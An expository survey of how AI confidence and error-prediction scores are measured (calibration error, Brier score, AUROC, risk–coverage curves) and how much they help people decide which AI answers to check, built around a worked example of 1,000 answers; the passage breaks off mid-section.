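# Judging AI error-prediction signals by their usefulness to human decision-makers

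## What is an error-prediction signal, and what is it for?

An error-prediction signal is a score or flag attached to a single AI output that indicates how likely that output is to be wrong. A program that reads X-rays might report "no fracture" with 70% confidence, or a chatbot might display a warning beneath an answer about drug doses. The signal is meant to help whoever receives the output decide whether to accept it, check it (look up a source, redo the sum, ask a colleague) or override it with their own judgement. It works when people catch the wrong outputs and don't waste effort on the right ones.

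Biologists already use an error-prediction signal from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. According to *pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, a score above 90 usually means that the backbone and side chains are both accurate. Above 70, the backbone is usually right, but some side chains may be misplaced. Below 50, either that stretch of the protein has no fixed shape or AlphaFold lacks the information to predict one. Researchers can use these scores to decide which parts of a predicted structure to rely on. But they also need to know that pLDDT measures only local structure, so high scores throughout a protein don't show that its parts are positioned correctly relative to one another.

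### Where the scores come from

Some scores come from numbers the AI already computes to produce its output. An image classifier computes a probability for each possible label, and the probability of the label it chooses can serve as a confidence score. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it might produce next, so a developer with access to those numbers can calculate the probability the model assigned to its answer.

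Other scores take extra work. A developer can put the same question to a language model ten times and count how often the answers agree. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven matching answers out of ten make a confidence of 0.7. This takes more computation than producing the answer once. The developer can use less by prompting the model to state a percentage, or by asking it whether it can get the answer right and reading off the probability it assigns to "Yes". The developer can also train a separate error detector on past answers marked right or wrong. A common version is the linear probe, a very simple model that takes the language model's internal activations as its input. Running a trained probe takes less computation than producing one extra token.

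The choice of method matters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. On the same questions, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. How well stated confidence works depends on the model. Yang and colleagues found it among the best methods for gpt-oss-20b and sometimes worse than random numbers for Qwen3-8B. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Methods that measure agreement between repeated answers did best overall, though the results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

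Scores also differ in what they predict. Yang and colleagues distinguish the chance that a particular answer is correct from the chance that the model would answer the question correctly on a typical attempt. These can differ because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A score for the question helps in deciding how much computing power to use on it. It is less useful to someone judging a single answer, because it would be the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

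### What people see

The same information can be shown to people in many forms. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed people chatbot answers with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, or a sentence advising them to double-check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed one group of participants a single bar under the whole answer, another group a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third group red shading behind individual words. A language model can also express doubt by hedging in its own prose. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats such hedges as a separate signal and compares them with token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated percentages.

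These choices are not cosmetic. The AlphaFold database paints scores from 70 to 90 light blue ("high confidence") and scores from 50 to 70 yellow ("low confidence"), so a 71 and a 69 look like different kinds of result. The UCSF Resource for Biocomputing, Visualization, and Informatics, in *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026), discourages the scheme for that reason, and its own software blends the colours gradually instead. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered medical questions with the help of identical AI answers, and the red shading made them agree with the AI more often, while the diagram made them search the web less. (The three displays also drew on different sources, token probabilities for the shading and stated confidence for the other two, so the form alone may not explain the differences.)

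Even a plain percentage is ambiguous. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they do show that designers can't count on everyone reading "85%" the same way. The guidance in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends using familiar categories or suggested actions instead, and keeping numbers for settings where people expect statistics.

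### A score inside a machine and a score in front of a person

Many error-prediction signals never reach a human reader. A program can use the score to withhold an answer, pass the question to a larger model, or hand the case to an expert. Ou and colleagues describe rejecting highly uncertain outputs as a primary use of these scores. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) give the rule for a program that predicts a quantity and is penalized by the square of its error. The program issues the prediction if the expected squared error is no larger than the penalty for abstaining, and otherwise defers. Because the rule treats a given score the same way every time, a developer can run it on a few thousand old cases with known answers and measure fairly exactly how it would have performed.

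People are different, partly because they know things that the score leaves out. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose without any warning, but may also struggle with the same questions as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores steered people towards the AI's high-confidence recommendations but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

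People already have habits for checking AI answers. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did. The rest checked some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

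Readers have limited time. A long answer may contain a dozen doubtful claims, and as *U-Lens* (2026) points out, readers still have to decide which deserve attention. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted a confidence score to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which makes the score more a guide to where effort should go than a measure of truth.

### An example in numbers

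Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Checking an answer takes 1 unit of some resource, such as a minute of somebody's time, and always fixes any error. Each error that goes unfixed wastes 10 of the same units. A detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | AI is wrong | AI is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (hits) | 90 (false alarms) | 170 |
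| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 810 (correct negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The names in the cells come from weather forecasting, where the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses the same table for forecasts of rain. Their meaning depends on which event the signal predicts, and here that event is always "the AI is wrong". A hit is therefore a flag on a wrong answer, and a false alarm is a flag on a right one. Some papers use "the AI is right" as the event, which swaps the labels. Confidence scores also describe the chance that the AI is right, so 80% confidence in an answer means a 20% risk of error.

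Letting through an answer that has a probability *p* of being wrong costs 10 × *p* on average, and a check costs 1, so checking is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1. This is the action threshold in this example. The AI's overall error rate happens to be 0.1 as well, so somebody who knew nothing else would have no reason to prefer checking everything over checking nothing. With the flags, they have reason to check only the flagged answers, because 47% of those 170 answers are wrong, far above the threshold, compared with 2.4% of the 830 unflagged answers.

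Fewer than half of the flagged answers (47%) are wrong, so a person who overrode every one instead of checking it would throw out 90 correct answers to get rid of 80 wrong ones. A flag can therefore justify checking an answer without justifying rejecting it.

The fraction of answers classified correctly is also a misleading measure of the detector here. The detector classifies 890 of the 1,000 answers correctly (80 hits and 810 correct negatives), but one that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly and catch no errors. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that, in weather forecasting, the fraction of correct forecasts for a rare event depends mostly on the days when the event doesn't happen.

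### Two kinds of reader

The usefulness of a displayed number depends on how its reader interprets it. Theorists usually assume one of two idealised readers. A literal reader treats a displayed risk of 40% as a 40% chance of error. An informed reader knows how often outputs with that score have been wrong, and acts on that frequency instead.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which the event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. Someone who takes the forecasts at face value will misjudge the probability in both cases, but someone who has noticed the pattern will read 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8 and lose nothing from the miscalibration.

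The difference can lead to wasted checks. Suppose the interface in the running example printed "12% risk" beside each of the 830 unflagged answers, whose true risk is 2.4%. An informed reader would check none of them, but a literal reader would check them all because 12% is above the action threshold, spending 830 units to prevent errors that would have cost 200.

Developers can relabel each score with the frequency observed in past data, so that readers don't need to know how to correct it themselves. Yang and colleagues did this for several models. On a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was further from its actual accuracy than random numbers were. The mean squared gap was 0.47 for the model and 0.31 for random numbers, and relabelling reduced the model's gap to 0.03. Part of that improvement may come from learning that the model rarely gets such questions right,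 which would help a reader who takes the scores literally but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Real people are probably neither kind of reader. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that actual decision-makers generally lack the ideal decision-maker's knowledge of how signals relate to outcomes. The interviews described above suggest that many don't take the number at face value either, if only because they disagree about what it refers to.

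### Honest, discriminating, useful

A score can be good in at least three ways. It can be calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated risk of 20% are wrong 20% of the time. It can discriminate, meaning that it separates wrong outputs from right ones. Or it can lead people to make better decisions than they would have made without it.

Neither calibration nor separation guarantees the other. If the interface printed "10% risk" beside all 1,000 answers in the example, the number would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them are wrong, but it wouldn't show anyone which answers to check. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same point about any forecast that only repeats the overall rate. If the interface instead printed 5% beside the flagged answers and 1% beside the rest, the separation would be exactly as good as the detector's, but a reader who took the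 numbers literally would see none above the threshold, check nothing and let all 100 errors through.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* shows that if a score is calibrated, taking it at face value is the best of all policies that depend only on the score. But a person also sees the answer itself and usually knows something about the subject, and the result doesn't cover decisions that use this information.

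In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value to people making decisions. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. Murphy warned that improving a forecast on a single measure of quality might not increase its value. Schneider and colleagues raise a similar complaint about machine learning, where researchers routinely rank error-prediction methods by calibration error and related metrics, although a good result on those does not necessarily lead to useful decisions. A developer who makes a score better calibrated, or better at separating wrong outputs from right ones, may therefore not help the people who see it make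 better decisions.

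## What do calibration error, AUROC and risk–coverage curves measure?

The two displays just compared for the 1,000 answers in the running example can also be written as confidence scores. Signal A shows 90% beside every answer. Signal B shows 95% beside the 170 flagged answers and 99% beside the other 830. Signal A is calibrated but can't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. Signal B can, but it is overconfident, so which signal looks better depends on the metric.

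### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the outputs into bins, which are groups with similar confidence. The evaluator then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Signal A fills one bin, with a confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 90%, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score. Signal B fills two bins. Of the flagged answers, 90 out of 170 are right, an accuracy of 52.9% against a displayed confidence of 95%. Of the rest, 810 out of 830 are right, an accuracy of 97.6% against a displayed confidence of 99%. B's ECE is therefore 0.17 × 0.421 + 0.83 × 0.014, or about 0.083.

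Signals with only two values are easy to sort into bins, but most real scores spread over a range. The evaluator then has to choose the bins, and the choice affects the ECE. Suppose a third signal showed 91% beside the flagged answers and 92% beside the rest. With a bin for each value, its ECE would be 0.111. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, both values would fall in the bin from 90% to 100%. The overconfidence on the flagged answers would then mostly cancel the underconfidence on the others, and the ECE would be 0.018.

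Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If A's scores differed only in the sixth decimal place and each bin held a single answer, each right answer would show a gap of about 0.1 and each wrong one a gap of about 0.9. The ECE would be 0.18, even though readers would notice no change in the scores. Two ECE values are comparable only if the evaluators used the same bins and roughly the same number of outputs.

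Errors can also cancel between different kinds of output in the same bin. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) checked the confidence of tool-using language models at several points in tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. Someone supervising the last steps would therefore trust the model too much if they relied on the pooled figure. The models' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

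### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Under signal A, each of the 900 right answers contributes 0.01 and each of the 100 wrong ones contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.090. Signal B averages 0.092. So B scores slightly worse than A, even though B gives its lower number to 80 of the errors and A singles out none.

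The reason becomes clear when the score is split into parts. For outputs grouped by identical confidence,

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + base-rate term

The calibration term is like ECE with the gaps squared. The resolution term is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when a signal sorts outputs into groups with very different accuracies. The base-rate term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.9 × 0.1, which is the same for every signal on the same outputs.

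| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Signal B | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

B's information about which answers are wrong is worth 0.028 on this scale, and its overconfidence costs 0.030. The total hides both. (The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and a later section explains how such rules average over many possible decisions.)

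The base-rate term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across AIs. A constant, perfectly calibrated signal has a Brier score of 0.090 if the AI is right 90% of the time and 0.25 if it is right half the time, though the signal is equally uninformative in both cases.

Some scores describe a question rather than a single answer, which complicates evaluation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts. A score of 0.7 is exactly right for that question, but its squared error averages 0.21 when an evaluator marks it against single answers. Yang and colleagues prove that marking against single answers always adds an error equal to the variance in correctness between attempts, so no score for the question as a whole can have a lower average error than this.

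### AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the fraction of all pairs of one wrong and one right output in which the wrong output has the lower confidence. Ties count as half, a convention stated in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

In the running example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. Under signal B they divide as follows:

- In 64,800 pairs the wrong answer has 95% and the right one has 99%, which is the correct order.
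- In 1,800 pairs the order is reversed.
- In 23,400 pairs both answers have the same score.

The AUROC is (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. Under signal A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers falsely flagged, as the evaluator moves the cut-off between flagged and unflagged answers. Only one cut-off separates B's scores, so its AUROC is the average of the share of errors that get the lower score (80%) and the share of right answers that get the higher one (90%).

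AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as the number of sampled answers that match. It also doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. If only 1% of the answers were wrong and the detector still flagged 80% of the errors and 10% of the right answers, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

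### What rescaling can and can't repair

Relabelling from past data would fix B's calibration by changing 95% to 53% and 99% to 98%, roughly the true accuracies of the two groups. The ECE would fall to nearly 0. The Brier score would fall from 0.092 to 0.062, because the calibration term would disappear while the resolution term stayed the same. The AUROC would remain 0.85, because the first group would still rank below the second. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the general rule that a strictly increasing rescaling never changes AUROC.

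Rescaling cannot give A any discrimination, because it only replaces the single value shared by all 1,000 answers with another. To do that, a developer would have to add information about individual answers, for instance by sampling each one several more times.

The word "strictly" matters because the developer could otherwise map both of B's values to 90%. B would then be identical to A, with an ECE of 0 and no way to tell which answers need checking. Recalibration methods that pool neighbouring scores can also erase some of the distinctions between answers, so it's worth computing AUROC again afterwards.

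This asymmetry is a reason to care more about discrimination. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) treat ranking as the core task because, they argue, effective methods for calibrating a ranking already exist. The argument is sound for a developer who has marked answers that resemble future ones, but weaker if the questions change. If the AI gets harder questions next month and answers only 80% of them correctly, A's 90% would be ten points too high, and B's new percentages might be wrong too.

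### Risk–coverage curves

A program can keep the outputs it is most confident about and withhold the rest. A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among the outputs it keeps, called risk, changes with the share it keeps, called coverage.

With signal B, a program that keeps only the 830 answers at 99% has a coverage of 83% and a risk of 2.4%. Keeping fewer leaves the risk at 2.4% on average, because B doesn't rank the answers within that group. Keeping more means accepting answers at 95%, which raises the risk, up to 10% at full coverage. With signal A the curve is flat at 10%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the error rate on average. With a perfect signal the risk would be 0 up to a coverage of 90% and would rise only after all the right answers had been kept.

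Real curves can look very different from one model to the next. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports accuracy at several levels of coverage:

- Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about.
- The curve for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was flat, like signal A's, because the model was confident about nearly everything.
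- DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions, but on only 55.1% of its most confident 30% and 11.3% of its most confident 10%.

A program that kept only R1's most confident answers would have selected for errors. A developer who noticed this could treat high confidence from R1 as a warning, provided the pattern held on new questions. Doing so would reverse the order of the scores, which an order-preserving rescaling can't do.

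Someone with a specific use in mind can read a single point off the risk–coverage curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns programs that identify molecules from mass spectra, reports how many predictions a program can make while staying under a chosen error rate. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* compares languages by measuring what share of questions in a language other than English a model can answer without exceeding its error rate on all questions in English.

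### The area under the curve, and its corrections

Researchers comparing many signals usually reduce each curve to one number, the area under it (AURC). This is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Signal A has an AURC of 0.100 and signal B has 0.031.

AURC depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how well the score ranks its outputs. Suppose a second AI is wrong only 2% of the time and shows 98% beside every answer. Its score is as useless as A's for finding errors, but its curve is flat at 2%, so its AURC is 0.020, which is better than B's 0.031. An evaluator who took AURC as a measure of the signal would choose this score over B's, even though B's is better at finding errors.

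Geifman and colleagues proposed a correction. Even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve, because at full coverage the program has to accept every error. For an AI with error rate *r*, the smallest possible area is approximately

*r* + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *r*)

which comes to 0.005 when *r* is 0.1. Subtracting it gives the excess AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking. The idea was to remove the AI's accuracy from the comparison, but the subtraction doesn't fully succeed. B's excess is 0.026 and the constant score of the second AI has an excess of 0.020, so the useless score still comes out ahead.

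Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this dependence on accuracy, which others had already found, to a deeper problem with how AURC weights errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight exactly. If *G* is the share of outputs whose confidence is no higher than that of a given error, the error's weight is −ln(1 − *G*). An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. In a sample of 1,000 answers, a mistake on the most confident answer adds about 0.0075 to the AURC, more than the whole area under a perfect curve in the running example. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in small samples but converges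 as the sample grows.

For example, Traub and colleagues compared two scoring methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking but the worse AURC, because it gave very high confidence to a few of its 446 errors. The researchers found ambiguous or mislabeled pictures among the highest-confidence errors.

Their alternative replaces the risk with what they call generalised risk: the share of all outputs, including the withheld ones, that are both kept and wrong. When the program keeps B's 830 answers, the ordinary risk is 20/830 and the generalised risk is 20/1,000. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, has a simple formula:

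AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

For B this is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.0185, so 1.85% of all outputs are accepted errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. An error's weight in AUGRC is proportional to its rank. An error at the 99th percentile therefore counts about twice as much as one in the middle, whereas under AURC it counts nearly seven times as much. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scoring methods by both measures on six image datasets, and the top three differed between the measures on five of them.

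AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking quality. Traub and colleagues intend this, since a system can reduce undetected errors by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. They only require that improving either one while the other is held fixed always improves the score. If the AI stays the same and only the signal changes, AUGRC ranks signals in exactly the same order as AUROC.

| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal B after relabelling | Constant 98% on a 98%-accurate AI |
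|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Excess AURC | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 0.010 |

The last column has a useless signal and a very good AI. AUROC is the only row in which B beats it.

Traub and colleagues also discuss a version by Cattelan and Silva that rescales the excess so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. B then gets 0.27 and both constant scores get 1, which is the right order. This version is still a linear function of AURC, so it keeps the heavy weight on confident errors. Someone who fears confident errors more than other errors might choose that weight, but they should know that a few bad labels can decide the result.

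### Which metrics researchers use

Most recent work on language models reports discrimination. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) lists 67 papers on language generation from the main archive of computational-linguistics research. Of the 36 papers from 2025 and early 2026, 27 report AUROC, 11 report ECE and 8 report the Brier score. Among the 31 older papers, AUROC and ECE were about equally common.

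Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, their survey of error-prediction methods for language models. Of 146 papers that test whether a score predicts correctness, 81 report only ranking metrics, such as AUROC and AURC. They add that researchers often describe ranking results as calibration, although ranking and calibration are different properties. Some comparisons are broader (Ou and colleagues applied seven metrics to their 21 methods), but a typical paper that announces a better signal gives no evidence about whether a person could take the signal's percentages literally.

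### When the labels are wrong

Computing any metric in this section requires knowing which outputs are correct. This is easy for multiple-choice tests, but free text has to be judged. Human judges are expensive, so researchers mostly use software. Of the 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz examined, 26 used another language model as the judge. Others counted overlapping words between the answer and a reference, or looked for an exact match. Only six used human labels, either their own or from an existing dataset. Of the 61 with an automated judge, 14 checked it against human judgements.

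Automated judges make mistakes. A word-overlap test can reject a correct answer that uses unusual words. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models used as graders changed their verdicts when researchers swapped in synonyms or listed the possible grades in a different order.

Even judge mistakes that are unrelated to the signal distort these metrics a lot. Suppose the judge in the running example gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong. It will call 90 of the 900 right answers wrong and 10 of the 100 wrong answers right, so half of the 180 errors it reports aren't real. A signal that flags exactly the 100 wrong answers would appear to have an AUROC of 0.74 instead of 1. Signal B would drop from 0.85 to 0.67 and signal A would stay at 0.5, so better signals lose more AUROC. The AI's accuracy would appear to be 82%, which would give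 signal A an ECE of 0.08 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Other mistakes by the judge can make a bad signal look good. Ilia and Aziz cite Santilli and colleagues, who found that answer length affects both signals and judges. Suppose a signal flags the 170 longest answers, but length is unrelated to correctness. The signal's true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge marks 50 correct answers among them as wrong, the measured AUROC will rise to 0.66 because the flags match more of the judge's verdicts.

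Ilia and Aziz measured this effect. They took four small language models' answers to trivia questions and other factual questions, some ambiguous, and had a person mark each answer. They then computed the AUROC of seven signals twice, once with the human labels and once with labels from automated judges of varying quality. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia questions, the best signal was the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 by human labels. Using labels from judges that agreed well with the human lowered this by 0.11 on average, and using labels from judges with middling agreement lowered it by 0.22. The worst signal had an AUROC of 0.69 by human labels, and the judges' labels lowered it by no more than 0.07.

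With Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, the poorest judges almost reversed the order of the signals. The signal that was really the best of the seven ranked sixth on average, and the one that was really the worst ranked close to first, with its AUROC inflated from 0.67 to about 0.96. With good judges, the best signal stayed at or near the top. For a few combinations of model and question set, however, the best signal benefited from bad labels. Each combination has about 100 marked answers, so the individual figures are rough.

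A judge's overall agreement with people only loosely indicated how well it would rank the signals. Two judges with similar agreement could rank them quite differently, because it matters whether their mistakes fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend testing a judge within the evaluation it will be used for, by having people mark a sample, computing the signals' AUROCs with both sets of labels, and checking whether the ranking stays the same. In their experiments, a fairly small sample was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. Human labels aren't perfect either. When two people marked the same answers, their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.88 for the trivia questions and 0.75 for the ambiguous ones.

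## How much could a signal help someone who used it perfectly?

None of the metrics described so far includes the cost of a mistake or the cost of a check, so they can't show how much better off the signal would make anyone. The running example includes both costs.

### The action threshold

In the running example, a check costs 1 unit and an uncaught error costs 10, so the action threshold is 0.1. In general,

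action threshold = cost of a check / loss from an error

The threshold rises if checks are unreliable. If a check caught only half of the errors, it would prevent half as much loss, so the threshold would double to 0.2.

Designers of classifiers have used a similar rule since 1970, when Chow proposed it for programs that can decline to answer. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, a program following Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If declining is one-fifth as bad as an error, the program should answer whenever its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, a person deciding what to check only needs to know which side of the threshold each answer is on.

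### What the flags are worth

Suppose someone checks every flagged answer and accepts the rest. Compared with accepting everything, each hit saves the loss from an error minus the cost of the check, which is 9 units. Each false alarm wastes 1 unit. Misses and correct negatives change nothing, because the person would have accepted those answers anyway. The gain per answer is therefore

base rate × hit rate × (loss − cost) − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost

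The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that get a flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that get one. In the running example this is

0.1 × 0.8 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63

or 630 units per 1,000 answers. Adding up the costs directly gives the same result. Accepting everything costs 1,000 units, while using the flags costs 170 for the checks and 200 for the 20 missed errors.

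A perfect signal would save 900 units, because 100 checks would still be needed. The flags therefore achieve 70% of the possible saving. *Predictability and economic value* uses this fraction to rate weather forecasts. When the action threshold equals the base rate, as it does here, the fraction is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The formula compares using the flags with accepting every answer, but without flags a person might do better by checking every answer. If a check cost 0.5 units, the formula would give the flags a value of 715 units per 1,000 answers. But checking everything would cost 500 units and using the flags would cost 285, so the flags would really be worth 215. If a check cost 0.2 units, the flags would be worth nothing because they wouldn't change what the person should do. Even an unflagged answer has a 2.4% risk of error, which is above the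 new threshold of 2%, so the person should check everything.

### The label and the information

An informed reader would gain the 630 units from signal B. A literal reader would gain nothing from it, because the risks it shows, 5% and 1%, are both below the threshold. Both readers would gain nothing from signal A, because it shows the same risk beside every answer.

| Signal | Risk shown (flagged / unflagged) | ECE | AUROC | Value to informed reader | Value to literal reader |
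|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% / 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% / 1% | 0.083 | 0.85 | 630 | 0 |
| B, relabelled from past data | 47% / 2.4% | 0 | 0.85 | 630 | 630 |
| B, exaggerated | 100% / 9% | 0.145 | 0.85 | 630 | 630 |

Relabelling a signal can fix its calibration, but it can't add the information needed for discrimination. Relabelling B therefore makes it useful to someone who takes its labels literally, while A would remain useless to everyone however it was relabelled.

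The last row shows that even a literal reader can get full value from poorly calibrated labels. The exaggerated version has a worse ECE than B, but both of its labels are on the correct side of the reader's threshold. The same labels wouldn't help a literal reader with a threshold of 5%, who would check all 1,000 answers. Calibration lets literal readers with different thresholds use the same labels.

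*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several agencies' daily solar flare forecasts over 577 days. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but poor at separating days with flares from days without, while Trinity College Dublin's separated them better but were badly calibrated. The Korean forecasts had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. Removing the part of each score that comes from miscalibration reverses the order, giving about 0.177 for the Korean forecasts and 0.159 for Dublin's. Both corrected scores are somewhat optimistic because the correction was fitted and tested on the same days. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts should prefer Dublin's. For someone who takes the stated probabilities at face value, the choice depends on how high the probability must be before they act. Even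 without correction, Dublin's forecasts led to lower losses at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones did better above 50%.

### When one signal is better for everybody

A developer choosing between two signals may not know what a check will cost, or may have users with very different costs. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because one signal is at least as good as the other whatever a check costs.

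In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. The general condition is abstract, but it is simple when there are only two possibilities, such as an answer being right or wrong. According to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), only the two kinds of mistake then matter, which here are missed errors and false alarms.

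One signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is nowhere below the other's. The ROC curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the AUROC.

The curve has to reflect how an informed reader would use the signal, with the scores ordered by how often outputs with each score are wrong and the points joined by straight lines. Signal B's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.8) to (1, 1). Points along a straight line represent checking some answers at random. Suppose a second signal flags 88 of the wrong answers and 450 of the right ones. It catches more errors than B, which flags only 80 wrong answers. But someone with B could check the 170 flagged answers and a random 369 of the others. On average, they would check the same 450 right answers and catch about 89 errors, one more than with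 the second signal. B is therefore at least as good for everyone, even though nobody would actually want to check at random.

*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) gives an equivalent form of the theorem. One signal is at least as good as another exactly when somebody could imitate the second by scrambling the first, without looking at the answers again. Su uses this to study how well an attacker could tell which of two nearly identical datasets produced an output, but the mathematics is the same.

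Blackwell's 1951 paper contains an even quicker test for signals with only two values. The better signal is the one whose higher group error rate is at least as high as the other signal's, and whose lower one is at least as low. B's groups have error rates of 47% and 2.4%. A detector that caught 85% of errors and falsely flagged 5% of right answers would have groups with error rates of 65% and 1.7%, so everyone should prefer it to B or be indifferent.

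A comparison based on "check or accept" also covers more complicated decisions, such as those where someone can also skim the answer, ask an expert or throw it away. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves that with two states it is enough to compare the signals on two-option decisions, one for each possible threshold. The best payoff in a decision with more options can be written as a sum of best payoffs in two-option decisions, so a signal that is at least as good in all of the simple decisions is at least as good in the complicated ones too.

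### When the curves cross

Often neither curve stays above the other. For example, signal C flags 72 of the 100 wrong answers in the same set of 1,000, and only 18 of the 900 right ones. Signal D flags 98 of the wrong answers but also 252 of the right ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.85, the same as signal B.

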